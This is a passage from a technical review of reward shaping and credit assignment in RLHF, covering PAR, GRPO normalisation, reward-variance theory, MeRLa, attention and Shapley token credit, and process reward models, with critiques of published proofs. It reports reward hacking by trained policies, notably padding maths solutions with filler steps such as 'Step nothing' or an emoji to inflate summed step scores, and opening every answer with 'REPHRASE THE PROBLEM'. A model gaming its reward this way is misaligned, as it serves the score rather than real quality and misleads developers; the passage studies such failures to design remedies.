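PAR did best after a full epoch, when several other policies were producing nonsense. But its best checkpoint was no better than that of the raw score, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who measured quality regularly and stopped in time would have done as well with no transformation, so PAR's practical benefit is that the stopping time matters less. (The abstract claims a lead of at least 5 percentage points on this benchmark. The lead over min–max was 3.8 points with the adjustment for length and 4.4 without it.)

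Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running mean, so the cap rises with the scores. Strengthening the KL penalty by raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate on raw scores. PAR reached a higher win rate at a similar raw score, which suggests that it does more than restrain the policy.

The main experiments used a β of only 0.005, a penalty so weak that the sigmoid still leaves strong incentives to raise the score. The optimal policy would favour a response 4 points above the reference over one 2 points above it by a factor of about 600 million. The factor is only 1.06 for a response 10 points above the reference compared with one 8 points above it. The cap starts to take effect at about 5 points above the reference. If a reward model makes serious errors below that level, PAR will not stop the policy from exploiting them.

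In longer runs of two epochs, PAR kept its win rate while those of WARM and min–max fell. But with Llama3-8B on Anthropic's helpfulness data, PAR's win rate stayed above 60% from step 10,000 to step 30,000 and then showed signs of over-optimisation. PAR worked about as well with one reference response as with ten, but much worse with none.

### Why GRPO undoes the cap

The effect of a transformation also depends on the training algorithm. Online DPO trains only on which of two responses the reward model scores higher, so an increasing transformation has no effect. GRPO usually divides each group's advantages by their standard deviation, which removes any linear rescaling.

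GRPO's normalization also removes much of the sigmoid's effect. For scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 above the reference, the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Applying the sigmoid first gives 1.57, 0.16, −0.87 and −0.87. If all four scores are 5 points higher, the sigmoid compresses them into a range of only 0.003, but GRPO rescales them to advantages of 1.50, 0.31, −0.91 and −0.91. The cap was supposed to weaken the incentive at such high scores, yet the updates are as large as before. In Fu and colleagues' GRPO experiment, PAR was only slightly better than the raw score before performance deteriorated.

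*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) guards against this kind of amplification in a method that steers a model's output during generation, without retraining the model. The method samples several responses to each prompt and limits the transformed reward to 1.5 times the range of their scores. When the scores are close together, the transformed reward therefore cannot greatly exaggerate the differences between them.

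### The spread of scores and the speed of training

A transformation that brings scores closer together can also slow training. Take a policy that chooses between two responses, picks the first with probability $p$, and has a single parameter, the log-odds of the first response. The slope of the expected score with respect to that parameter is

$$p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2),$$

and the variance of the score is $p(1-p)(r_1-r_2)^2$. If both responses are equally likely and score 1 and 0, the slope is 0.25. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, the ranking is the same but the slope is only 0.005, so learning starts 50 times as slowly. The slope is also small if the better response is very rare, however high its score.

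Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version for language models. Let $t$ be the training time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a given amount, measured by the learned score or by true quality. Then

$$t \ge C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $C$ depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the length of responses and the network. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. A small slope at the start would not be enough to prove this, since the slope might grow quickly. The proof shows that low variance also keeps the higher derivatives small, so the policy cannot quickly escape the flat region.

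Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, while variance depends on the gaps between their scores. A second theorem uses this difference to construct two extreme reward models. The first ranks every pair correctly but scores likely responses almost equally, so training can take arbitrarily long. The second ranks one good response first and nearly all the others in the wrong order, but true quality still improves within a time that depends on how likely that response was at the start. A third theorem shows that which of two reward models trains faster can depend on the starting policy. The second and third theorems assume a separate parameter for every response, and all three assume exact gradients, which developers can only estimate from samples.

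To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model as the true measure of quality and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several substitutes, with all scores put on a common scale. One substitute ranked every pair correctly but left small gaps between scores, with a variance of 0.11. Another ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. Training against the accurate one improved true quality much more slowly. Across six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one epoch, while accuracy on a standard dataset had a correlation of −0.51. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation for accuracy is weak evidence of a general pattern, because there were only six models and one was built to be accurate and slow.

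For the first couple of epochs, training on some substitutes improved true quality faster than training on the true measure. With longer training, their gains levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score. However, it was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise to match.

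Multiplying all scores by 10 would raise their variance a hundredfold, but it would also multiply the noise in the estimated gradient, and preliminary tests found no benefit. *ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to discrete rewards and reports better performance and faster convergence. The theorem doesn't explain that result, because noise unrelated to the response leaves each response's average reward, and therefore the exact gradient, unchanged. Any speed-up would have to come from something else, such as extra exploration.

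The theorem does help explain how PAR holds a policy back. Suppose a policy's responses are equally likely to score 1 above or 1 below the reference. The raw scores have a variance of 1, which the sigmoid reduces to 0.053. If the policy's scores all rise by 5 points, the raw variance is still 1, but the variance after the sigmoid is only 0.00006. This low variance slows training at high scores, where the reward model is assumed to be unreliable. If the reward model is accurate there, PAR slows real improvement as well.

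Initial reward variance only partly predicts training speed. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a case in which the true reward has higher initial variance than a flawed one but trains the policy more slowly. The true reward gives partial credit to a mediocre response, so the policy concentrates on that response, the variance collapses, and the best response becomes hard to find. The flawed reward wrongly scores the mediocre response as bad, so the policy moves directly to the best one.

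### A learned bonus for whole responses

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposes a method, MeRLa, that is meant to bring the 1999 guarantee to RLHF. A small network reads the prompt and the complete response and outputs a bonus $B(x,y)$. After training this network on 64 auxiliary tasks, the method freezes it and adds 0.3 times the bonus to the reward model's score. To support the claim that the optimal policy is unchanged, Chu writes the bonus as a sum of potential differences over the tokens,

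$$B(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(x,y_{\le t}) - \Phi(x,y_{<t})\big].$$

With γ = 1, the shaping terms add up to $\Phi(x,y) - \Phi(x)$. Chu's theorem does not require the potential of the finished response to be zero, so this difference can make a worse response score higher than a better one. Chu concludes in the proof that the policy does not affect the sum, because the sum depends on the first and last states, but the last state is the response the policy has just written.

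MeRLa also adds a training penalty meant to keep the bonus close to potential-based form. The penalty's low final value, 0.0034, is not evidence that the optimal policy is unchanged, although Chu cites it as such, because any bonus fits the formula if the potential is $B(x,y)/\gamma$ at the last token and zero before it.

If the final potential were zero, the bonus would be the same for every response to a prompt, and GRPO would cancel it. Yet Chu reports that MeRLa, used with GRPO, raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 84.3% to 90.8% and accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 44.5% to 53.4%, averaged over three runs on one 8-billion-parameter model. If these gains are real, the bonus must have changed the relative scores of responses to the same prompt. This is plausible because the bonus network, like a reward model, is trained partly to score preferred responses above rejected ones.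 MeRLa may therefore work by correcting the reward model, but an invariance theorem cannot show that the correction is right, so separate evidence is needed.

The stability figures are hard to interpret. The paper's summary of its contributions lists 37% lower reward variance and 41% less training instability, but its analysis gives 41% as the reduction in reward variance. The analysis doesn't name the baseline, define instability or mention the 37%. On 2,000 held-out pairs, the standard deviation of the reward fell from 0.80 to 0.35, a 56% reduction, which corresponds to an 81% reduction in variance. A narrower spread doesn't necessarily mean steadier training, because adding a bonus changes the scale of the reward. Razin and colleagues' results suggest that a narrower spread could mean slower training.

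Chu also reports that MeRLa reached 90% of its final reward within 150 steps, compared with 250 for DAPO (a variant of GRPO) and more than 350 for PPO. Each percentage is relative to that method's own final reward, so the methods may differ in quality when they reach 90%. The comparison leaves out GRPO without the bonus, the run needed to isolate MeRLa's effect on speed.

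## Spreading one score over the tokens of a response

Redistribution, as in the four-token example from the opening section, keeps a response's total reward and changes only when the policy receives it. The simplest form gives every token an equal share, while more elaborate forms give larger shares to the tokens that seem to have contributed most to the score.

### Attention weights as shares

Most reward models are transformers, networks that process each position in a text by taking a weighted average of information from other positions. The weights, called attention weights, are positive and sum to 1. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Chan, Sun and colleagues, uses them to divide the score among the tokens, in a method called Attention Based Credit (ABC). ABC takes the weights from the last layer, at the position where the reward model produces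 its score, and rescales them to sum to 1 over the response. If the finished response scores $r_C$ and token $t$ has weight $\alpha_t$, the token receives $\alpha_t r_C$. The last token also receives the usual $r_C$.

This doubles every response's total, so Chan and colleagues usually mix the two parts:

$$r_t = m\,\alpha_t r_C + (1-m)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,r_C .$$

With a score of 1, weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, and $m$ = 0.5, the four tokens receive 0.05, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.65. The method adds almost no computation because the reward model already computes the weights while scoring the response. But the policy and the reward model must split text into the same tokens.

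Because attention weights are positive, every token's reward has the same sign as the score. If a review that praises the acting and mocks the plot scores 2, the tokens in both parts receive positive rewards.

### A potential that depends on the future

Chan and colleagues argue that ABC preserves the optimal policy because each token's share is a difference in the potential

$$\Phi(s_t) = r_C\sum_{k\le t}\alpha_k .$$

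The subtraction is correct, but the 1999 theorem requires Φ to be a function of the state, and this Φ is not. The state is the text written so far, whereas $r_C$ and the weights come from the finished response. Suppose a policy writes "The film was" and then finishes the review in two ways. If one version scores 4 and those three words have 30% of the attention, their potential is 1.2. If the other version scores −3 and the same words have 20%, their potential is −0.6.

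The paper partly avoids this by defining $r_C$ as the score of the response that the policy would write from the current text. If the policy always picks its most likely token, there is only one such response, so Φ depends only on the state while the policy stays the same. But the difference in potential then equals the token's share only if the next token is the one the policy would have picked. Any other token leads to a different response, with a different score and different weights. The proof therefore fails for these other tokens, which a comparison of policies has to consider.

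The conclusion still holds for a simpler reason. The mixed formula leaves every response's total unchanged, so with γ = 1 each policy's expected return is also unchanged and the same policies are best, with or without a KL penalty. This argument also covers $m = 1$, which Chan and colleagues exclude from their proposition. The unmixed version preserves the ranking too, but it doubles the score, which halves the effect of the KL penalty.

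### The wrong choice at the last token

Policy-gradient methods that use per-token rewards usually evaluate a token by its return-to-go, which leaves out the rewards on earlier tokens. This is normally harmless because a token cannot affect those rewards. ABC is an exception, because each earlier token's share of the score depends on how the response ends.

The following counterexample is a new, unpublished calculation. Two responses are identical up to the last token, where the policy chooses between a and b. The rewards follow the unmixed version.

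| Last token | Score | Weight of last token | Rewards on earlier tokens | Reward on last token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 2 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.72 + 0.8 = 1.52 | 1.6 |

Option a gives the better response and the higher total, but b has the higher return-to-go. A critic does not correct this, because it subtracts the same baseline from both options. A learner that follows the return-to-go would therefore shift towards b. Potential-based shaping could not cause this reversal, because it lowers both returns-to-go by the same amount. In the mixed version, b has the higher return-to-go whenever $m$ is above about 0.48.

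The size of the error depends on the zero point of the scores, which human comparisons leave arbitrary. If the reward model scored both responses 0.5 lower, the last token would receive 0.75 for a and 0.57 for b, and the learner would correctly choose a. If it scored both 5 higher, the last token would receive 9 for a and 11.02 for b, so b would lead by ten times the true difference in a's favour.

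Equal shares can cause the same problem when responses differ in length. Suppose a policy has written ten tokens. It can finish with one more token and score 1, or write ten more and score 0.5. With equal shares and no separate final reward, finishing has a return-to-go of 1/11 (about 0.09), while continuing has 0.25. If all responses have the same length, equal shares scale every return-to-go at a given position by the same factor, so the ranking of the choices doesn't change.

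A learner could avoid the error by judging every token by the response's total reward, but redistribution would then have no effect. Hindsight shares like these affect training only if they change the return-to-go, and that change can bias the updates.

Later authors have accepted the original proof. Bahrpeyma lists ABC among the methods that exactly preserve the optimum, and Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeat the claim in *SCAR*, though they criticise attention as a measure of credit. The mistake in the proof resembles the one in the 2015 advice method, whose potential depended on the action as well as the state. How often such reversals occur in real training is unknown. Experiments on ABC measure policies by the original score, so a large and frequent bias should have lowered its results.

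### The 2024 experiments

Chan and colleagues compared ABC with dividing the score equally among the tokens and with giving the whole score at the end. On each task, all three methods used the same PPO settings. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Policy | Attention shares | Equal shares | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 7.21 ± 0.39 |
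| Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.03 ± 0.13 |
| Single-turn dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 5.78 ± 0.14 |

The film reviews provide the best evidence of a speed-up. Over ten runs, ABC matched the baseline's highest average reward in fewer than half the steps. Its reward rose steadily with $m$ and was highest at $m$ = 1. ABC also had a higher reward at almost every KL divergence from the reference model, so its gain did not come simply from moving further from that model. Giving every token an equal share did worse than the single score, so it mattered here which tokens got the reward.

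The other two tasks give much less support for using attention. In summarisation, the intervals overlap. In dialogue, equal shares achieved 0.66 of the 0.77 improvement over the baseline, about 86%, without any information about which tokens mattered. An automated judge preferred ABC's answers to the baseline's 69% of the time, but that test did not include equal shares, so the preference may have little to do with attention.

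Response length could explain why equal shares helped in dialogue. Chan and colleagues forced film reviews to be longer in stages, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. As length increased, more of the baseline's runs failed, though the successful ones did about as well as before. All the methods with per-token rewards, including equal shares, stayed stable. The researchers did not tune the settings extensively, and other settings might have prevented some of the baseline's failures.

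PPO's usual advantage estimate offers a plausible mechanism. Before the critic has learned anything, the estimate multiplies a reward by a factor, typically 0.95, for each token it lies ahead. If a 100-token response scores 1, the first token's advantage is about 0.006 when the whole score arrives at the end and about 0.2 when the score is split equally across the tokens. For a 25-token response, the figures are 0.29 and 0.58. Splitting the score equally therefore strengthens the early signal much more in long responses, though it adds no information.

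ABC also reduced the critic's training loss in dialogue, which Chan and colleagues attribute to less noisy targets. Part of the reduction may come from smaller targets instead. Spreading a score evenly over a long response cuts the average squared return-to-go to about a third, so even a critic that always predicted zero would have a lower loss.

### Credit from removing text

Cao and colleagues argue that attention is a poor measure of credit because it cannot be negative and the last layer shows only part of how a reward model computes its score. In one of their examples, ABC gave much of the credit to a full stop. Their method, Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards (SCAR), instead measures how the score changes when parts of the response are missing.

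It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among the members. The members here are $N$ segments of text. For any subset $S$ of them, $v(S)$ is the reward model's score for the response with all other segments replaced by blank spaces, and $v$ of the empty set is 0 by definition. Segment $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

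This is the average change in score from adding the segment, taken over every possible order of adding the segments one at a time.

Take the response "The plot drags, but the ending is superb", split at the comma. Suppose the first half scores −2 alone, the second scores 4 alone, and the whole response scores 3.

| Order of adding | Change from first half | Change from second half |
|---|---|---|
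| First half, then second | −2 | 3 − (−2) = 5 |
| Second half, then first | 3 − 4 = −1 | 4 |
| Average | −1.5 | 4.5 |

The two values add up to 3, because Shapley values always add up to the score of the whole. ABC with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would have given the halves 1.2 and 1.8, rewarding the complaint about the plot. SCAR assigns each segment's value as a reward at the segment's last token, and it can mix these rewards with a final score, as ABC does.

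Cao and colleagues prove that SCAR preserves the optimal policy. They introduce the proof as an application of potential-based shaping but never construct a potential. What they show is that every response keeps its total, which is enough for the result but does not protect the return-to-go. For example, suppose an opening scores 3 alone, and the policy must choose between two endings. The first scores 1 alone and brings the response to 5. The second scores 3 alone but mostly repeats the opening, so it brings the response only to 4. The Shapley values of the endings are

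$$\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(5-3)=1.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12(3)+\tfrac12(4-3)=2,$$

so the repetitive ending has the higher return-to-go. It still does if SCAR makes up 80% of the reward and the final score 20%, the mixture that Cao and colleagues used in two of their three tasks. (This counterexample is also a new calculation.)

### Costs and results of SCAR

Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of segments, or about a million scores for a 20-token response if each token is a segment. Cao and colleagues reduce the number of segments by using phrases or sentences instead of tokens. They also use an approximation called the Owen value, which arranges segments in groups. For each segment, it considers subsets only within that segment's group and includes or leaves out every other group as a whole. The number of scores then grows with the square of the number of segments.

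The method still takes substantial compute. In summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter policy, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours with token-level segments and 7 with phrases, for a similar reward. At equal GPU time, the token-level version lagged behind ABC, while the phrase-level version reached a higher reward than the baselines. That comparison is only suggestive because it used one run per method.

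*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025), a later account by one of SCAR's authors, gives the average reward on held-out prompts after training, over five runs.

| Task | Score at the end | Equal shares | ABC | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 8.48 ± 1.60 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 2.85 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
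| Single-turn dialogue | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 6.59 ± 0.01 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

SCAR had the highest average on every task, and its training curves generally rose fastest. Automated judges preferred its summaries to the baseline's 61.2% of the time and to ABC's 60.3%. In dialogue the figures were 56.3% and 54.9%. The reward model scored ABC's summaries well above the baseline's, but the judges preferred SCAR's summaries to both by almost the same margin. This suggests that much of ABC's extra reward did not reflect better summaries.

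The dialogue results conflict with those of Chan and colleagues, although both teams used a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA policy, the same 3-billion-parameter reward model and Chan and colleagues' code. ABC and equal shares both beat the single final score in the 2024 results but lost to it in the later ones. The 2024 figures are averages during training and the later ones are final results, so ABC might have learned faster but finished lower. But Chan and colleagues suggested that ABC could also find better final policies, and these figures do not support that for dialogue.

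On summarisation, Cao and colleagues reported "difficulties in reproducing the results" and switched to another team's code and a smaller model. They did not say what went wrong, so this does not amount to a failed replication. But it leaves the 2024 summarisation results, which were already inconclusive, without independent support.

### Scoring the text so far

*RED* (2024) describes a way to redistribute a score without using hindsight. As *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) explains the method, each token receives the change it makes to the reward model's score of the text so far:

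$$r_t = r(x,y_{\le t}) - r(x,y_{<t}).$$

These rewards add up to the final score minus the score of an empty response, and the score of an empty response depends only on the prompt. The potential is the reward model's score of the unfinished text, set to zero at the end, so this time the 1999 theorem applies in full. In the example with two endings, the better one receives 5 − 3 = 2 and the repetitive one 4 − 3 = 1.

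As with any potential, however, a speed-up has to come from less noisy updates or from a critic that bootstraps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, reports that RED improved PPO training compared with equal credit. (The survey describes RED as a small model trained on the reward model's internal states, which does not match the formula above.)

Prefix scores may also be unreliable, because developers usually train reward models on complete responses. Zhang makes this objection to methods that score partial text. It also applies to SCAR, because a response with blanks in the middle is at least as unusual as one that stops early.

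Outside language models, Holmes and Chi (2025), in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, train a transformer to predict the return of a whole episode. They then estimate each step's reward by removing the attention to all other steps in the final prediction. They store these rewards before training the agent, which receives the stored reward for the most similar state and action, so its reward doesn't depend on what it does later. But the rewards don't have to add up to the original return, so they may change the best policy, and Holmes and Chi justify the method only by its results. On simulated control tasks, agents trained this way often earned more of the original reward than agents rewarded only at the end, and in some cases they came close to agents rewarded immediately.

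### Weighting the update instead of the reward

GRPO usually cancels any redistribution that keeps the total, so some newer methods weight the update itself. *ARCA* (2026) multiplies the advantage of the whole response by a separate weight for each token:

$$A(x,y)\sum_t w_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad \sum_t w_t=1 .$$

Its control gives every token a weight of $1/T$. Because the weights always add up to 1, no scheme can appear better merely by increasing the total weight on the updates.

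Weighting after subtracting the baseline removes the dependence on an arbitrary zero point. If options a and b from the earlier counterexample form a group of two, their average score is 0.9 and their advantages are 0.1 and −0.1. Weights of 0.5 and 0.9 change these to 0.05 and −0.09 at the last token, so both updates favour a. In larger groups, weighting can still distort the updates. For example, if three responses score 1, 0.9 and 0.2, the best two have advantages of 0.3 and 0.2. The same weights change these to 0.15 and 0.18, so the second-best response is reinforced more than the best.

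*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) isolates the contribution of individual tokens more clearly than the ABC experiments did. Its method, P2T, takes a model's score for each step of a solution and divides it unevenly among the step's tokens. Accuracy was 48.0% with a reward for the outcome alone, 50.6% when every token also received its step's score, and 53.8% with P2T. So 3.2 of the 5.8 points gained came from distinguishing between tokens within a step. Changing the strength of the division from 0.25 to 1 moved accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

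P2T worked better when it used only the size of each token's estimated effect. Including the sign lowered accuracy to 52.6%. This weakens the argument that credit must be able to go negative to be useful, at least when step scores already separate good steps from bad ones.

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* found the opposite in a different setting. Its method, DATC, weights each token by how well the policy's update there agrees with the direction that would raise the reward model's score. When the researchers removed the direction and kept only the sizes, win rates fell to 1.53% and 1.23% on two benchmarks of general answers. The full method beat RED and P2T on all four measures, with the same 14-billion-parameter starting model and optimisation settings. However, as with SCAR's win over ABC, the comparison comes from the paper that introduced the winning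 method.

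## Rewards for intermediate reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each intermediate step of a response, which adds new information, whereas redistribution only divides up an existing score. Developers use these models mainly for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final result. In the studies below, the base reward therefore comes from that check, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, rather than from a model of human preferences.

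### Labelling the steps

For training, a program first divides solutions into steps, often at line breaks. A person or another program labels each step, and a language model with a small extra output layer learns to predict the labels. In the version Lambert describes, the layer predicts one of three labels (wrong, neutral or right), and the loss includes only the last token of each step. A 300-token solution with six steps therefore provides six training signals.

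Having people label every step is expensive. Yang and colleagues credit the team that built the PRM800K dataset with the first large-scale effort to do so. The cheaper method takes the solution up to a given step, has a language model complete it several times, and checks how often the completions reach the right answer. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used eight completions and labelled a step correct if any of them succeeded. This standard is generous, because a mistake that leaves each completion only a 10% chance of success would still be labelled correct 57% of the time. Yang and colleagues cite a later finding that labels based on completions are often worse than human ones.

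The two kinds of label also differ in whether they measure a step's correctness or its usefulness in reaching the answer. For example, restating the question is a correct step that brings the answer no closer, while an incorrect step can be useful if it rules out a dead end.

### Sums and differences

A developer can reward each step with its score or with the change in score since the previous step. The table compares two solutions under both schemes and gives the lowest score, which a later method uses.

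| Solution | Sum of scores | Sum of changes, last score kept | Sum of changes, zero at the end | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps scoring 0.9 each | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Ten steps scoring 0.8 each | 8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Summing the step scores favours the longer solution, even though each of its steps is worse. An alternative is to reward the change in score at each step, which treats the latest score as a potential that starts at 0 at the prompt. With γ = 1, the shorter solution earns 0.9 for its first step and nothing for the next four, because its score stays at 0.9. The total reward equals the last score regardless of the number of steps, so padding a solution does not increase its reward.

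The last score is still a bonus, so a solution that ends on a plausible-looking step gets a larger one. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the solution removes this bonus, and the 1999 theorem then applies.

The algorithms that most language-model developers use largely cancel correct shaping, as explained in the section on speed. The four best-known proposals all change the learner's incentives in some further way, and no invariance theorem covers any of the versions the researchers trained with.

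### Padding and two repairs

In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested whether step scores help when added to a checker's verdict. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, weighting the checker's verdict at 5 and the process reward model's scores at 1. The table gives accuracy on the MATH benchmark after five epochs, both when the model always picks its most likely token and when it samples.

| Reward | Most likely token | Sampled |
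|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Checker only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Checker and a learned outcome score | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Checker and summed step scores (after one epoch) | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| With clipping | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With the difference rule | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With both | 31.44% | 28.20% |

When the scores were summed, the policy learned to pad its solutions with extra steps. In one example, it solved a problem about a number sequence in five steps, then added lines such as "Step nothing" and a step that was only an emoji. The process reward model gave each of these only 0.12 to 0.20, but there were enough of them to bring the return to 146. The learned outcome score made no difference, presumably because the checker already gave the same information more accurately.

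The clipping rule replaces each step's score $r$ with $\min(r-\eta, 0)$, where $\eta$ is a threshold. Steps that score above the threshold get zero and steps below it get a penalty, so extra steps never add reward. The rule can still change which solution is best, because a correct solution with several low-scoring steps is penalized for each one.

Gao and colleagues' difference rule rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-last step keeps its full score and the last gets nothing. When these rewards are added up, every score cancels except the first step's, so the total no longer grows with the solution's length but still depends on how the solution begins. Potential-based shaping would subtract the previous step's score instead of the next one's.

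The return-to-go from any step before the last is that step's own score plus the checker's weighted verdict. As with attention-based shares, a step also affects the reward on the step before it, which the return-to-go leaves out. If a policy is ready to give a correct answer, answering immediately has a return-to-go of 5, while first writing another step that scores 0.9 has a return-to-go of 5.9. The rule therefore limits the total reward from padding but still gives the policy an incentive to delay its answer. Gao and colleagues don't discuss this incentive. They found that training with the rule was stable, so the incentive may have been too weak to matter. Clipping the scores before applying the rule removes the incentive, because an extra step can then add at most 0. Clipping combined with the rule also had the highest accuracy in the first column of the table.

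They then applied both rules to six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Each training batch had 1,024 questions for the smaller models and 4,096 for the larger, with eight solutions per question. Compared with using the checker alone, average accuracy on MATH rose by 0.4 percentage points when the models always chose the most likely token and by 1.2 points when they sampled tokens. The paper gives no error bars for these small gains and reports no speed-up. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still lists both rules as remedies for padding.

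### Progress under a second policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reported a much larger gain. They reward a step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer when a second policy, the prover μ, takes over. If the prover would succeed 30% of the time before the step and 50% after it, the step earns 0.2. This is the step's advantage under the prover, $A^\mu(s,a)$. The policy π trains on

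$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a),$$

where $Q^\pi$ is its own chance of success after the step. A model called a process advantage verifier predicts the progress term.

The prover has to differ from the policy. If they were the same, the second term would repeat information that the policy gradient already uses, and the average update would have the same direction as one based on the outcome alone. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can succeed after almost any step. Suppose the policy has a 30% chance of success after one step and 50% after another. A prover that succeeds if any of 32 attempts does has a chance above 99.99% after either step, so it barely distinguishes them. If the policy's chances are instead 2% and 10%, a prover with four attempts has chances of 8% and 34%, which makes the better step easier to recognise.

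Advantages under a fixed policy are a form of shaped reward, so an invariance theorem would apply if the learner added up the progress rewards over the rest of the solution. The sum from state $s$ onward is the final verdict minus $V^\mu(s)$, the prover's chance of success from that point. The $V^\mu(s)$ term cancels on average, which leaves the outcome reward multiplied by $1+\alpha$.

Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress, as TAMER credits each action only with its own feedback, so the progress term still affects the average update and can mislead. Suppose one step gives the policy a 90% chance of success and the prover a 30% chance, while another gives them 80% and 50%. With α = 5, the value they used for their smaller model, the second step scores 0.9 higher, even though the policy is more likely to succeed after the first.

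In place of invariance, they offer a lower bound on how much one small update improves the policy. The bound grows with the variance of the prover's advantages and with their agreement with the policy's own. The proof appears to reverse a sign when it drops the KL term. Redoing the calculation for a small update gives an improvement proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\pi(s,a)^2\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\,A^\mu(s,a)\big],$$

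averaged over the states that the policy visits. (This correction is a new, unpublished calculation.) On this formula, a prover that distinguishes sharply between steps helps only if it tends to agree with the policy about which are better. Suppose the policy always succeeds after step a and always fails after step b, the prover does the reverse, and both steps are equally likely. With α = 2 the reward favours b, so the update makes the policy worse, whereas the published bound promises no loss.

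In their reinforcement learning experiments, Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on MATH, using REINFORCE with a learned baseline. Training ran for 10,000 and 5,000 iterations respectively, at a batch size of 32. The comparison runs used outcome rewards alone. With progress rewards, both models finished more than 7 percentage points more accurate and needed about a sixth as many iterations to match the comparison runs. The abstract gives slightly lower figures, over 6% for the accuracy gain and 5 to 6 times for the speed-up. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for the larger policy, although the policies overtook their provers within a few updates.

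These iteration counts exclude the computation needed to build the verifier. Its training set contained over 300,000 partial solutions for each policy, and Setlur and colleagues estimated the chance of success from each partial solution with about 20 completions. That is roughly 6 million completions, compared with 320,000 solutions in the 10,000-iteration run if each batch held 32. Completions are shorter than full solutions and a verifier can be used for several runs, but for a single run, building it probably took far more computation than it saved.

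When the reward was the prover's chance of success after a step, instead of the change in that chance, the policy began every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The prover could still solve the problem after this step, so the step earned a reward. Under the progress reward, which is the change, it earns about zero. With exact values for every possible step, the two rewards would give the same update, because they differ only by an amount that is fixed before the policy chooses a step. The failure came from learning from a limited number of samples, where a positive reward reinforces whatever the policy happened to try.

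### Updating the step model during training

A fixed process reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the solutions it learned from, and new step labels are too expensive to collect continuously. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid step labels. Their method, PRIME, trains a second language model $\pi_\phi$ and rewards each token by

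$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The sum of these rewards over a response is the model's log-odds that the answer is correct. After each batch, PRIME compares this sum with the checker's result and updates $\pi_\phi$.

The verdict constrains only the total, so it is not obvious where the credit for individual tokens comes from. The formula settles this, because the token probabilities of each model have to add up to 1. As a result, the running total after any partial response equals

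$$\beta\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}\big],$$

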